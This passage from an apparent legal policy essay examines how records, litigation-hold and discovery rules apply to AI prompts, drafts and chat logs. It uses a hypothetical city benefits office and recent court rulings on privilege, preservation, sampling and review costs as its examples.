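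The legal position is simpler when a customer talks directly to the firm's chatbot. The firm has received a message from the customer and sent one in reply, so both are likely to be records.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers under the SEC, told firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 of June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, suggests that firms consider storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting, and tracking which model version they used and when. The report creates no new legal duty. A firm that ignored these suggestions would not automatically break Rule 17a-4, but it might struggle to show an examiner how it supervised the AI tool.

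Rule 17a-4 is stricter than SB 524 about what happens after a document becomes a record. A firm that stores records electronically can comply by using a format that nobody can alter. Since 2023, it can instead use a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, and lets the firm recreate the original. Such a system would make police edits much easier to audit. But in the bond fund example, the protection starts with the version of the email the broker sent, which no longer contains the promise of a guaranteed return.

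### Papers that contradict the auditor's conclusion

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded large quantities of documents about its client Enron as the energy company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required the SEC to make rules on audit records. In January 2003, the SEC adopted Rule 2-06, which requires accountants to keep certain papers for seven years after they finish an audit or review of a listed company's accounts.

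A document falls under the rule if it meets two conditions:

- Somebody created, sent or received it in connection with the audit or review.
- It contains conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data related to that work.

The rule also requires accountants to keep material that supports their final conclusions, and material on a significant matter that is inconsistent with those conclusions. One example of inconsistent material is a record of how colleagues resolved a difference in professional judgement. The SEC originally proposed to cover anything that "cast doubt" on the conclusions, but adopted the narrower test of inconsistency after accountants objected.

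When the SEC adopted the rule, it said firms would generally not need to keep superseded drafts, notes on those drafts that reflect preliminary thinking, or earlier copies with typing errors. But firms must keep a draft if it contains information on a significant matter that is inconsistent with the final conclusion.

The rule covers electronic records whether or not a person wrote them. Suppose an AI tool reviews a company's contracts and reports that the company booked $40 million of revenue a year too early. The auditor investigates, decides the timing was correct and approves the accounts. The audit firm should keep the tool's analysis because it conflicts with the auditor's conclusion on a significant matter. If the tool had only produced three differently worded summaries of the same finding, the firm could normally discard the first two.

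This test would work well in the benefits office. The office could delete a draft with the wrong income limit if the household was over the correct limit anyway, but would have to keep it if the correction turned a refusal into an approval. Software could flag many such reversals by comparing the outcome in each draft with the outcome in the letter, without relying on the caseworker to notice.

Under the Australian test, whether a draft must be kept depends on how much it contributed to the decision, and a rejected draft may have contributed nothing. Rule 2-06 covers rejected drafts because they conflict with the result. But the accountant decides what counts as significant, and has an interest in deciding that an awkward paper doesn't. The SEC tried to limit this by requiring an objective analysis of the facts. The regulator that inspects audit firms can question the choice, but only if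 something in the file shows that the paper existed. Rule 2-06 would also let an organisation discard many of the small errors it needs to measure how well staff review drafts.

| Law | What organisations must keep | Period | Who can inspect it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 524 | First AI draft of a police report, and an audit trail of the user and recordings | As long as the official report | The police agency; others through court procedure, since SB 524 grants no access | Later AI drafts, edits, who made them, and the officer's spoken or typed input |
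| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs of events in high-risk systems | A suitable period, normally at least six months | National authorities, on request | Possibly the text of drafts; all systems that aren't high-risk |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Business communications that a broker-dealer sends or receives | Three years for most | The SEC, FINRA and state regulators | Probably prompts and drafts that only one person saw |
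| SEC Rule 2-06 | Audit papers, including those inconsistent with the conclusion on a significant matter | Seven years | The SEC and the audit regulator | Most superseded drafts, and errors the accountant considers insignificant |

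## When deleting AI drafts becomes destruction of evidence

California's SB 524 and the SEC's rules each cover one line of work, but a lawsuit can require any organisation to keep its AI drafts, even those due for destruction under its retention schedule. Until an organisation has reason to expect a lawsuit, it may delete drafts on a regular schedule unless another law forbids it.

### When the duty to preserve begins

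The US Supreme Court accepted ordinary deletion policies in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the criminal case over the shredding of Enron documents. A jury had convicted the accounting firm of persuading its staff to destroy documents. The justices unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge's instructions let jurors convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong or had a particular official proceeding in mind. They also observed that companies often adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that a manager who tells staff to follow a valid policy in ordinary circumstances does nothing wrong.

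The leading civil ruling, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), held that a party that reasonably anticipates litigation must suspend routine destruction of documents and put a litigation hold in place. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* quotes the ruling on this point. Laura Zubulake was suing the bank for sex discrimination, and some of its emails and backup tapes had gone missing. UBS's duty to preserve evidence began about four months before she filed a formal complaint, because people at the bank already expected her to sue. The bank didn't have to keep every email, but it couldn't destroy "unique, relevant evidence that might be useful to an adversary".

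A benefits office turns down applicants every week, and the mere chance that one of them will sue probably doesn't oblige it to keep every draft. The committee that wrote the current federal rule on lost electronic evidence advised judges to consider how much notice a party had that a lawsuit was likely and that the information would be relevant. In the same note, reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 37*, the committee cautioned against hindsight.

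### The benefits letter on a 30-day timer

Suppose the city's system deletes chats after 30 days, as King County's does, and the caseworker wrote the refusal letter on day 0.

| Applicant threatens to sue | What the city does | What happens to the draft | Breach of duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Stops the timer on day 12 | It survives | No |
| Day 10 | Nothing | The timer deletes it on day 30 | Yes |
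| Day 29 | Stops the timer on day 31 | The timer deletes it on day 30 | Arguable, since the city had one day to act |
| Day 40 | Stops the timer at once | It went on day 30 | No |

If the applicant threatens to sue on day 10, the city has 20 days to change a setting before the draft is deleted. If the threat comes on day 40, the duty to preserve the draft begins after it has been deleted.

The duty begins when the city expects a lawsuit, which can be before anyone threatens one. If a supervisor emailed the city's lawyers on day 15 to warn that this applicant would probably sue, the duty would probably begin then, even if the applicant didn't threaten to sue until day 40. A threat on day 40 obliges the city to keep whatever is left, such as an earlier version of the Word document into which the caseworker pasted the second draft. In Microsoft's system, expired chats can take days to disappear,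 so the chat containing that draft might still exist.

Issuing a litigation hold doesn't by itself turn off automatic deletion. In *Goldstein v. Denner* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery described a hedge fund's head trader who had set an iPhone to delete texts after 30 days and never changed the setting after receiving a hold. The court held that anyone who receives a hold has to learn enough about their systems to prevent automatic deletion.

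### The tests in Rule 37(e)

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits what a federal court may do about lost electronic information. State courts have their own rules, some of them similar. The table shows how the federal tests apply to the draft that the timer deleted on day 30.

| Test | Question for the court | What the court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Should the city have kept the draft for this lawsuit? | If not, nothing under the rule |
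| Loss | Has every copy gone? | If one survives, the city can produce it in ordinary discovery |
| Reasonable steps | Did the city make a reasonable effort to keep it? | If so, nothing, even though the draft has gone |
| Replaceability | Can more discovery restore or replace it? | Order that discovery and decide who pays; if it works, nothing further |
| Prejudice | Does the loss harm the applicant's case? | Order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" |
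| Intent | Did the city mean to stop the applicant using the draft in the lawsuit? | Presume the draft was unfavourable to the city, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against the city |

A court can act if the applicant shows either prejudice or intent. If the applicant shows prejudice, the court can repair the harm, for example by excluding a piece of the city's evidence or letting the applicant tell the jury about the missing draft. If the applicant shows intent, the court can impose the severe penalties without a separate finding of prejudice, although the committee advised judges not to use them when the lost information was relatively unimportant.

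Reasonable steps need not be perfect. A city that exported its chats and then lost them in a flood would normally face no penalty. Judges may also consider the city's resources and the routine, good-faith operation of its systems. The 2006 version of the rule protected parties from sanctions for routine, good-faith deletion in all but exceptional circumstances. Since 2015, routine good-faith operation has been only one factor, and a party that expects a lawsuit may have to suspend routine deletion.

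A deleted AI draft is harder to replace than a deleted email, which the recipient may still have, and rerunning the prompt is no substitute. Other records can sometimes supply part of what was lost. eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer who deleted a ChatGPT account whose history a judge wanted to inspect after finding doubtful quotations in a brief. Subscription emails showed that the lawyer had bought the paid version four days before filing the brief, despite having testified to using the free one, but they couldn't show what ChatGPT had written. The court based the sanctions on its powers over lawyers' conduct rather than on Rule 37(e).

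Prejudice is also hard to prove, because the applicant has never seen the draft. The rule doesn't specify who must prove it, and the committee thought it could be unfair to put that burden on the party that didn't lose the material. Suppose the applicant claims that nobody checked the model's work. The lost draft, which gave the limit as $2,100, would have shown that the model got the figure wrong. Comparing the draft with the letter would also have shown that the caseworker corrected the figure, which is the city's best answer to the claim.

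The committee had this kind of uncertainty in mind when it restricted the severe penalties to intentional loss. Some courts had let juries infer that evidence a party lost through negligence was unfavorable to that party. But carelessly lost information might have helped either side, so its loss is poor evidence of what it contained.

Breaching the duty to preserve evidence doesn't prove intent. EDRM's *Plaintiff Sold Her Cell Phone After Litigation Commenced* (2026) reports that a federal court in Illinois said so in March 2026 in *Hernandez v. DiBiaso*, reasoning that otherwise every violation of the rule would count as intentional. But a court can still find intent when an organisation leaves automatic deletion running. Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026) reports that another federal court in Illinois found in July 2026 that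 the insurer Cincinnati had intentionally destroyed evidence. Cincinnati's opponent had argued that the insurer failed to suspend the automatic deletion of staff and underwriting files, and the court largely agreed.

A dispute over ChatGPT's logs shows that the remedy for deleting evidence can depend on whether a court finds prejudice or intent. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers including the *New York Times* that are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, allege that it deleted billions of chats after the first of their lawsuits. To cure the prejudice they claim, they want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on a sample of 20 million chats. They also want the court to tell the jury about the deletions and to treat the logs as proof of substantial copying, and they argue that a finding of intent would support all three measures. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers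 were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

### The *New York Times*'s missing chat logs

The *Times* had lost AI logs of its own, from ChatExplorer, an internal tool that sends employees' prompts to OpenAI's models. The *Times* made the tool generally available on December 13, 2023, two weeks before it sued OpenAI, so it should have expected litigation by then.

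According to the *Times*, its in-house lawyers did order a hold on the logs. The employee who had to carry it out believed that a one-year preservation policy already covered them, but they were in a part of the logging system that kept data for 90 days. OpenAI put the loss at about five months of logs, from November 2023 to March 2024. After discovering the mistake, the *Times* moved the logs to a section that keeps data for 360 days and sent a second copy to storage that keeps data for ten years.

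OpenAI and Microsoft asked the court for all the surviving logs, and OpenAI also asked to question a *Times* representative for four hours about the missing ones. Magistrate judge Ona Wang (2025), in *Opinion & Order Re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs*, refused both requests. The lawsuit concerned what OpenAI had done with the newspaper's articles, so logs of how journalists used a chatbot at work were not relevant. Rule 37(e) therefore did not apply to their "inadvertent loss", and the court imposed no sanctions.

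The ruling does not excuse the mistake, because Wang never decided whether the *Times* had taken reasonable steps and relied on the newspaper's own filing for the account of the one-year policy. If a city employee made the same error about the benefits drafts, and the applicant was suing over how the office wrote the letter, the drafts would plainly be relevant. The court would then have to apply the remaining tests. An honest mistake would probably rule out the severe penalties, but the city might still have to remedy any harm to the applicant's case.

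### Drafts on the provider's servers

Rule 34 of the same federal rules requires a party to produce material in its "possession, custody, or control". Control extends to material that a party has the legal right or practical ability to obtain, according to Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods. An organisation may therefore have to produce drafts stored on an AI company's computers.

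Whether the city controls its AI chats depends on the type of account. With Microsoft 365 Copilot, the city sets the retention period and can search the chats, so it almost certainly controls them. If the city's own software calls a model through an API, the contract and settings determine whether the city can retrieve old exchanges or extend the provider's 30-day retention period. If it can do neither, it may have to save each exchange itself once it expects a lawsuit. Kilpatrick advises lawyers to find out which of these options exist before telling anyone that a hold is fully in place.

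Subject to Inquiry cautions that judges may be more reluctant to find that a company has control when it licenses an AI tool than when it built the tool. But providers may disclaim control too. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI told the court that it did not have possession, custody or control of the logs of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations. If the customer successfully argued the same, no party to a lawsuit would have a duty to keep those chats. Courts should be sceptical of this argument from a customer with a contractual right to export the chats.

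Chats in the caseworker's private ChatGPT account are harder to preserve. The city doesn't have the password and usually has no right to demand it, though it can ask the caseworker to save the chat. Lawyers disagree about how much an employer must do to preserve such chats. Subject to Inquiry warns American companies that their duty to preserve evidence may cover free consumer accounts. Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026) says English employers will often have no such duty unless the material is on a device they control.

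### How English rules differ

In England and Wales, the duty also begins before anyone files a claim, as soon as litigation is "in contemplation". The procedural rules are more explicit than the American ones about what must happen then. Solicitors must tell their clients to preserve documents, including electronic ones that a retention policy would otherwise delete. In the Business and Property Courts, which hear larger commercial disputes, Practice Direction 57AD requires parties to suspend relevant deletion, write to the employees and former employees concerned, and take reasonable steps to stop third parties destroying documents they hold on the party's behalf. Although it was not written for AI providers, that last requirement fits them well.

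A "document" is anything that records information, so prompts, outputs and logs can all qualify. Lewis Silkin knew of no English decision on preserving AI material as of August 2026. *Provimi France v Stour Bay* (2022), a case about ordinary files, resembles what happened at the *Times*. An in-house lawyer who didn't know English procedure misunderstood advice about what to keep and put no hold in place, and documents that might have mattered were permanently deleted under a retention policy.

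English procedure has no single sequence of tests like the one in Rule 37(e). Where the loss of evidence has caused prejudice, judges have ordered a party to pay costs, drawn adverse inferences, ordered experts to recover deleted data and, in serious cases, struck out a claim or defence. An English city that allowed the draft to be deleted on day 30, after a threat of litigation on day 10, would be in breach, as an American city would, but the penalty would be harder to predict.

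### Does the duty to preserve already secure oversight?

The duty to preserve evidence is useful for oversight because it applies to private companies that no records law covers, and to rejected drafts as well as the text that somebody sent. A court can also specify what must be kept, as Wang (2025) did in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* by ordering OpenAI to keep users' chats. An organisation facing a lawsuit might therefore seem to need no further rule about drafts.

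But most decisions never lead to even the threat of a lawsuit. Suppose five of the office's 1,000 refused applicants threaten to sue within 30 days, and the city keeps the drafts of their letters. Five cases are far too few to measure how often caseworkers catch the model's mistakes. The applicants who threaten to sue are also unlikely to be typical, since they have to know their rights and perhaps find a lawyer. Most applicants won't know that a model wrote their letter, so they have no reason to ask for its drafts.

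The duty can also give organizations a reason to delete drafts early. If the city had shortened its timer from 30 days to seven, the draft would already have been gone when the threat came on day 10, and the city would not have broken any duty to the applicant. With zero data retention, the provider would have had nothing to save. Under *Arthur Andersen*, wanting to keep information from others does not by itself make an ordinary deletion policy wrongful.

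This strategy has limits. A company that already expects a lawsuit can't safely switch to tools that erase their contents. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) reported OpenAI's allegation that Elon Musk's company xAI directed employees to use auto-deleting message tools while planning to sue. Public bodies also can destroy records only when a retention schedule allows it. And an organisation that deletes early loses evidence that could help it, such as the corrected income limit.

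A court also will not necessarily enforce other laws on keeping drafts. The committee behind Rule 37(e) noted that an organisation can breach a separate retention duty without breaching its duty to the other side in a lawsuit. For example, if a California police department deleted a first draft in violation of SB 524 before anyone expected litigation, a federal judge could not penalise the loss under Rule 37(e).

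Once a dispute begins, fear of sanctions can push organisations to keep too much. The committee rewrote the rule in 2015 partly because parties were spending too much effort and money on preservation in case a judge later decided they had done too little. The same city might therefore delete thousands of drafts that an auditor could have used, but keep every chat connected with one applicant's dispute, however trivial.

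## Handing over prompts in a lawsuit, and what it costs

A litigation hold only stops an organisation from deleting its chats. Once the lawsuit is under way, lawyers have to search those chats, pick out the relevant ones, remove anything the law protects and give the rest to the other side. An organisation that deleted its chats before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit has less of this work to do and fewer awkward statements to explain.

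*Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes how demands for prompts can burden a company in a lawsuit. A company's product develops a fault, and a manager pastes internal emails and a draft legal assessment into a consumer AI tool on a personal device. The manager asks what the company's risk is, what plaintiffs will probably allege and how to answer questions under oath, then forwards the result to the legal department. When customers sue, they demand every prompt, output, setting and log about the fault. The company has to argue about whether using the tool gave up confidentiality, look for copies on personal devices and the provider's servers, and prepare witnesses for questions about what they typed. Even if the company wins all these arguments, it has spent money on legal fees, faced delays and weakened its position in settlement talks.

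The article is sponsored content by two litigators, and it gives no figures. But the problem they describe could arise in an ordinary lawsuit.

Careless wording adds to the risk. Suppose the caseworker in the benefits office had asked the model to "make this sound final so they don't bother appealing". The applicant's lawyer could present that as an admission that the office discourages appeals, even if the caseworker only wanted a clear letter. Under the federal rules of evidence, a party can generally use what an opponent's employees wrote about their work as evidence against that opponent. The employer often finds it harder to use the same employees' statements in its own favour, so a careless prompt may reach a jury more easily than a conscientious one.

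### Which prompts lawyers can withhold

*Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. *Work product protection* covers material prepared because of an expected lawsuit. It is stronger for *opinion work product*, which reveals a lawyer's thinking, than for *fact work product*, such as a list of dates.

The prompts behind the refusal letter qualify for neither protection. The caseworker wrote them as part of ordinary work, with no lawyer involved and no lawsuit expected, so the city would have to hand them over if they were relevant. Most of the early rulings on AI prompts deal with a harder case, in which somebody used the model because of a legal dispute.

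In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their work without permission. Their lawyers had tested ChatGPT before suing and included supporting results in the complaint. OpenAI wanted the other tests too, and in June 2024 magistrate judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to produce them. Illman treated the tests as closer to facts than opinions. He also found that OpenAI couldn't repeat them without the exact prompts and account settings, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025).

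Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overturned the order that August. The lawyers had written the queries, and what they chose to ask ChatGPT revealed how they thought about the case. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) explains that the other side can get such material only if the lawyer's thinking is itself at issue and the need for it is compelling. OpenAI had shown neither. The decision protects lawyers' thinking, but it left OpenAI unable to see how many tests had failed.

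The number of failures became a central issue in a lawsuit by music publishers, who accuse Anthropic of infringing their copyright in song lyrics. In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, a May 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, magistrate judge Susan van Keulen followed *Tremblay*. The publishers had already produced the nearly 5,000 exchanges they relied on, and she refused Anthropic's demand for the rest.

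By December, the publishers planned to have investigators and their own staff testify that, even after Anthropic had added safeguards, they could still get lyrics out of Claude with prompts that "anyone could do". Van Keulen held that Anthropic couldn't cross-examine these witnesses properly without seeing their failed attempts. According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic’s Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026), she ordered the publishers to produce every prompt and output that the witnesses had used since the lawsuit began. Her order included prompts that lawyers had drafted and passed to a witness, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) points out, but not those that only lawyers had used. For tests from before the lawsuit, the publishers only had to provide statistics.

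Van Keulen reasoned that a party that reports how many infringing outputs it got must also reveal how many prompts it tried. Ten infringing outputs are strong evidence that infringement is easy if the investigator tried ten prompts, but weak evidence if the investigator tried 1,000. The publishers therefore had to count the disputed results, the prompts that Claude's safeguards blocked and the other harmless answers, as well as the infringing outputs.

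A city could face the same demand. If it defended its letters by producing 12 drafts in which caseworkers had corrected the income limit, the applicant could reasonably ask how many drafts in total had contained a wrong limit. The city would have no good answer if it had saved only the drafts that caseworkers corrected.

Disclosing part of a chat can also expose the rest. In *T.B. v. Big Brothers Big Sisters of New York City* (2025), a lawyer disclosed part of a ChatGPT transcript. According to Kilpatrick, the New York trial court held that this waived work product protection, and ordered production of the full exchange that had led ChatGPT to supply a supposed summary of an article.

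Organisations can't protect routine tests from disclosure just by having a lawyer request them. In October 2025, the federal court handling the copyright cases against OpenAI considered a spreadsheet of employees' ChatGPT prompts and outputs, supposedly made at the direction of in-house counsel. Kilpatrick reports that the court found no privilege, because the spreadsheet contained no legal advice or entries by lawyers and wasn't labelled privileged.

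That ruling may discourage some organisations from auditing their AI drafts. If the benefits office compared 1,000 drafts with the final letters and found that staff had missed half the errors, an applicant's lawyer could probably obtain the results. An audit that the city's lawyers designed for a particular lawsuit would have a better claim to protection than a routine quality check.

### Prompts that a client writes alone

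Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to work out possible defences after learning that he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers hadn't asked him to write the documents, but he later shared the contents with them and claimed that the documents were protected.

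In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) let prosecutors read the defendant's chats with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim of attorney-client privilege. The chats weren't confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' chats and disclose them to others. Judge Rakoff found the purpose of the chats a closer question. Because no lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, the test was whether he intended to get legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude's answers include disclaimers that it does not give legal advice. Sharing the chats with his lawyers later did not make them privileged. Work product protection failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the chats did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

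On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced that decision in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan took a very different view of ChatGPT. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, refused to order Sohyon Warner, who was suing without a lawyer, to hand over material about her use of AI in the case. He found the request irrelevant or, at best, disproportionate, and added that work product protection would have covered the material anyway. A party loses that protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way likely to put it in an opponent's hands, and Patti considered ChatGPT a tool rather than a person.

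The facts partly explain the difference. Warner was in effect her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers and didn't consult them before using Claude. But the judges also disagree about whose thinking the law protects. Rakoff wanted to protect lawyers' thinking, and rejected an earlier ruling that had extended the doctrine further. The federal civil rule covers material prepared "by another party or its representative", which supports Patti's reading in civil cases.

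Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that he also left open how the law treats AI use by lawyers and the use of AI tools that aren't available to the public. Cox and Dabdoub advise companies to buy business licences, partly to avoid Heppner's result. A business licence may help to show that chats were confidential, but the chats still wouldn't be with a lawyer.

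### The expert's missing prompts

A party's expert can also be made to reveal prompts. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert witness is the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter the documents Shell had produced. Oreskes testified that she had used "AI as a sieve".

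In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts. He reasoned that an expert's method is open to discovery and includes the choice of which documents to work with. The two sides had agreed to protect experts' notes, drafts and communications, but Farrish found the agreement too unclear to cover prompts, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) stresses that the ruling was about the ordinary scope of expert discovery, not privilege.

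Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November. He also held that the prompts were part of the basis for Oreskes's opinions, which an expert's report must disclose, because they helped determine what she read. The foundation has until December 18 to comply. But Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that nobody kept a complete record of the prompts, and the foundation had told Shell in August 2025 that it had not stored any experimental ones.

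After the May order, Mayer Brown worried that opponents would demand full histories of prompts, refinements and system instructions, even when nobody had kept them in the ordinary course of work. An expert may try dozens of questions before settling on a method, and the courts have not yet distinguished prompts that shaped an opinion from abandoned early attempts.

Still, the lack of a complete record didn't keep the foundation out of a dispute, which has lasted more than a year. The incomplete record also makes the expert's work harder to defend. A prompt asking for "documents that show Shell knew about climate risks" would produce a one-sided selection, while one asking for "every document that mentions climate risks" would not. With the exact wording, both sides could have checked which kind of prompt Oreskes's team had used.

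Applied to the benefits office, the rulings suggest the following results, assuming that each item is relevant to the applicant's lawsuit.

| Material | Would the city have to hand it over? |
|---|---|
| The caseworker's prompts and drafts for the refusal letter | Yes, since they are ordinary work |
| Prompts that the city's lawyer wrote to test a defence | Probably not, unless the city relies on the results |
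| The same prompts, if a caseworker ran them and will testify about the results | Yes, including the failures |
| The caseworker's private chat with Claude about being sued | Uncertain, since *Heppner* and *Warner* point different ways |
| A routine audit of drafts that the legal department requested | Probably |
| Prompts that the city's expert witness used to select letters for study | Probably, under the Connecticut ruling |

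### Cheap to store, expensive to read

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 staff, and each has 20 exchanges a day with an AI model on 250 working days a year. That makes 5 million exchanges a year, which take up 50 gigabytes at 10 kilobytes each.

Suppose each person also starts five agent runs a day, and each run leaves a 4-megabyte log. These 1.25 million runs add 5 terabytes a day, or 100 times as much as the chats.

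The table assumes a storage price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, close to recent list prices for ordinary cloud storage. It also assumes a reviewer can read 50 exchanges an hour, and agent logs at the same speed per kilobyte.

| One year's material | Size | Cost of storing it for a year | Time to review 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million exchanges | 50 gigabytes | $15 | 1,000 hours |
| 1.25 million agent runs | 5 terabytes | $1,500 | 100,000 hours |

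Reading 1% of the exchanges would cost $100,000, assuming a rate of $100 an hour. Nobody would read agent logs in full, because they contain many repeated files and routine tool responses, but lawyers would still need a defensible way to search them.

The retention period therefore matters mainly because it changes how much there is to review, and this is the best numerical argument for deleting chats early. If the organisation deleted chats after 30 days, it would hold about 410,000 exchanges at a time, and reviewing 1% of them would take about 82 hours. If it kept them for six years, it would hold 30 million, and reviewing 1% would take 6,000 hours.

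The assumed reading speed is realistic. K&L Gates' *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026) reports that the *New York Times*, in opposing the request for its ChatExplorer logs, estimated that reviewing about 80,000 entries would take more than 1,300 hours, a rate of about 60 an hour. The *Times* had an interest in overestimating the hours, but its rate is still slightly faster than the one assumed here.

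Review was already the main expense before generative AI. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a RAND study by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of 57 large cases at eight companies, found that review typically made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents, and collection and processing made up the rest.

Software can reduce the reading. In a 2011 comparison, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found that people using software to rank documents had to read only 1.9% of them on average, with results at least as good as those of people who read everything. At that rate, the 1,000 hours would fall to 19. The teams in that comparison were skilled and most of the documents were emails, so an ordinary office with years of chats might save less. A careful lawyer would also want a person to check the documents for privileged material before handing them over. If the person using AI to choose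 documents is an expert witness, the Connecticut ruling means that the search may produce more prompts to hand over.

Labeling each chat with its case number may save as much money as good software. The 1% figure fits a large lawsuit about how the whole office uses AI. One applicant's appeal might involve two prompts and two drafts, which a lawyer could read in minutes if the chats were labeled. Without case numbers, the lawyer would have to search 5 million exchanges for a surname, and would miss any chat in which the caseworker left out the name.

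### What proportionality limits

Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. A dispute over one household's rent support would rarely justify a search of every caseworker's chats.

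The court's treatment of the *Times* and OpenAI shows that the amount of data a party must hand over depends heavily on its relevance. Judge Wang refused the request for the newspaper's 80,000 entries as irrelevant and disproportionate. But in December 2025, she ordered OpenAI to produce millions of de-identified user chats because they bore directly on whether its models reproduced copyrighted work. K&L Gates concludes that even a huge volume of AI data may be discoverable if the case justifies it.

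Sampling can make such a request manageable. In the song lyrics case, the publishers wanted Claude exchanges about lyrics, which the experts expected to make up only 0.006% of the total. They disagreed about how precise the sample should be. The publishers wanted a margin of error of 5%, Anthropic offered 25%, and van Keulen chose about 11.3%. The usual formula for the number of exchanges needed is:

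sample size = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × e²)

Here p is the expected share of relevant exchanges, e is the margin of error as a fraction of that share, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With p at 0.00006 and e at 0.113, the formula gives a sample of about 5 million exchanges, the number the judge ordered. The publishers' margin would have required about 26 million exchanges, and Anthropic's would have required about 1 million.

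The sample had to be large because lyrics were so rare. If 6% of the benefits office's drafts contained an error, a sample of about 4,700 would give the same precision. A reviewer reading 50 drafts an hour could finish them in 94 hours.

Van Keulen also let Anthropic label the whole sample confidential, because she accepted that reviewing and redacting each exchange to protect users' privacy would be impractical, if not impossible. A city could ask for a similar order, although letters about named households would need stronger protection than a random sample of chats.

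A party may have to preserve far more material than it ever has to produce. In July 2026, a judge told Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million Claude prompts and outputs for litigation over song lyrics, according to *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026). At 10 kilobytes each, they would occupy about 5 terabytes and cost around $1,500 a year to store at the price assumed above. Engineers' time would add to that, but keeping 500 million records is less of a burden than it sounds unless somebody has to read them all.

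Proportionality does less to reduce the cost of arguing about what must be handed over. By the time of Van Keulen's December order, the publishers and Anthropic had asked her three times to resolve versions of the same dispute. A company with less money might have settled the lawsuit rather than pay lawyers to argue that a request was excessive.

### When the drafts help the side that kept them

The hours of review, the disputes over access and the risk that a court will misread an innocent sentence all count against keeping drafts. Some of the legal exposure that worries companies does not, because it doesn't harm the public. For example, an office that misled applicants should lose its case if a saved prompt proves it.

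Keeping the full chat reduces that last risk. The caseworker who asked for a letter that sounded "final" might have told the model, one prompt earlier, to put the appeal deadline in bold at the top. A lawyer with both prompts could show that the caseworker wasn't hiding the right to appeal. If only the awkward prompt survived, because somebody had pasted it into an email, the city would have to rely on the caseworker's memory.

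The date of a chat can matter as much as its wording. Suppose an employee says a manager dismissed them for reporting a safety problem. If a chat shows that the manager was drafting the dismissal letter two weeks before the report, it might be the employer's best evidence.

Deletion also doesn't stop the other side from asking what happened. Cox and Dabdoub expect lawyers to ask witnesses what they typed, what answer they got and whether it influenced a decision. They warn that judges will become sceptical if a company has no controlled system and its witnesses give inconsistent answers. They advise companies to provide approved tools for legal work, with clear access and retention rules, and to assume that all other prompts are ordinary business records, rather than to delete everything.

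## Privacy objections to keeping prompts and drafts

The organisation that kept the drafts bears the cost of discovery, but privacy objections concern the people who appear in them, most of whom had no say in the decision to keep them.

In the benefits case, the refusal letter needs only the applicant's name and address, the household's income and the limit. The application form that the caseworker uploaded might also include the children's dates of birth, a bank account number, a partner's illness and the landlord's phone number. The prompts also show how long the caseworker took to write the letter and how often they missed a mistake.

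| Person | What the working materials may add to the letter | Why the person might want them kept |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The full form, and false statements that the caseworker removed | To show that the office relied on an error |
| Caseworker | The wording and time of each prompt, and errors they overlooked | To show that they checked the letter |
| Partner, children, landlord | Health, dates of birth, contact details | Usually no reason |

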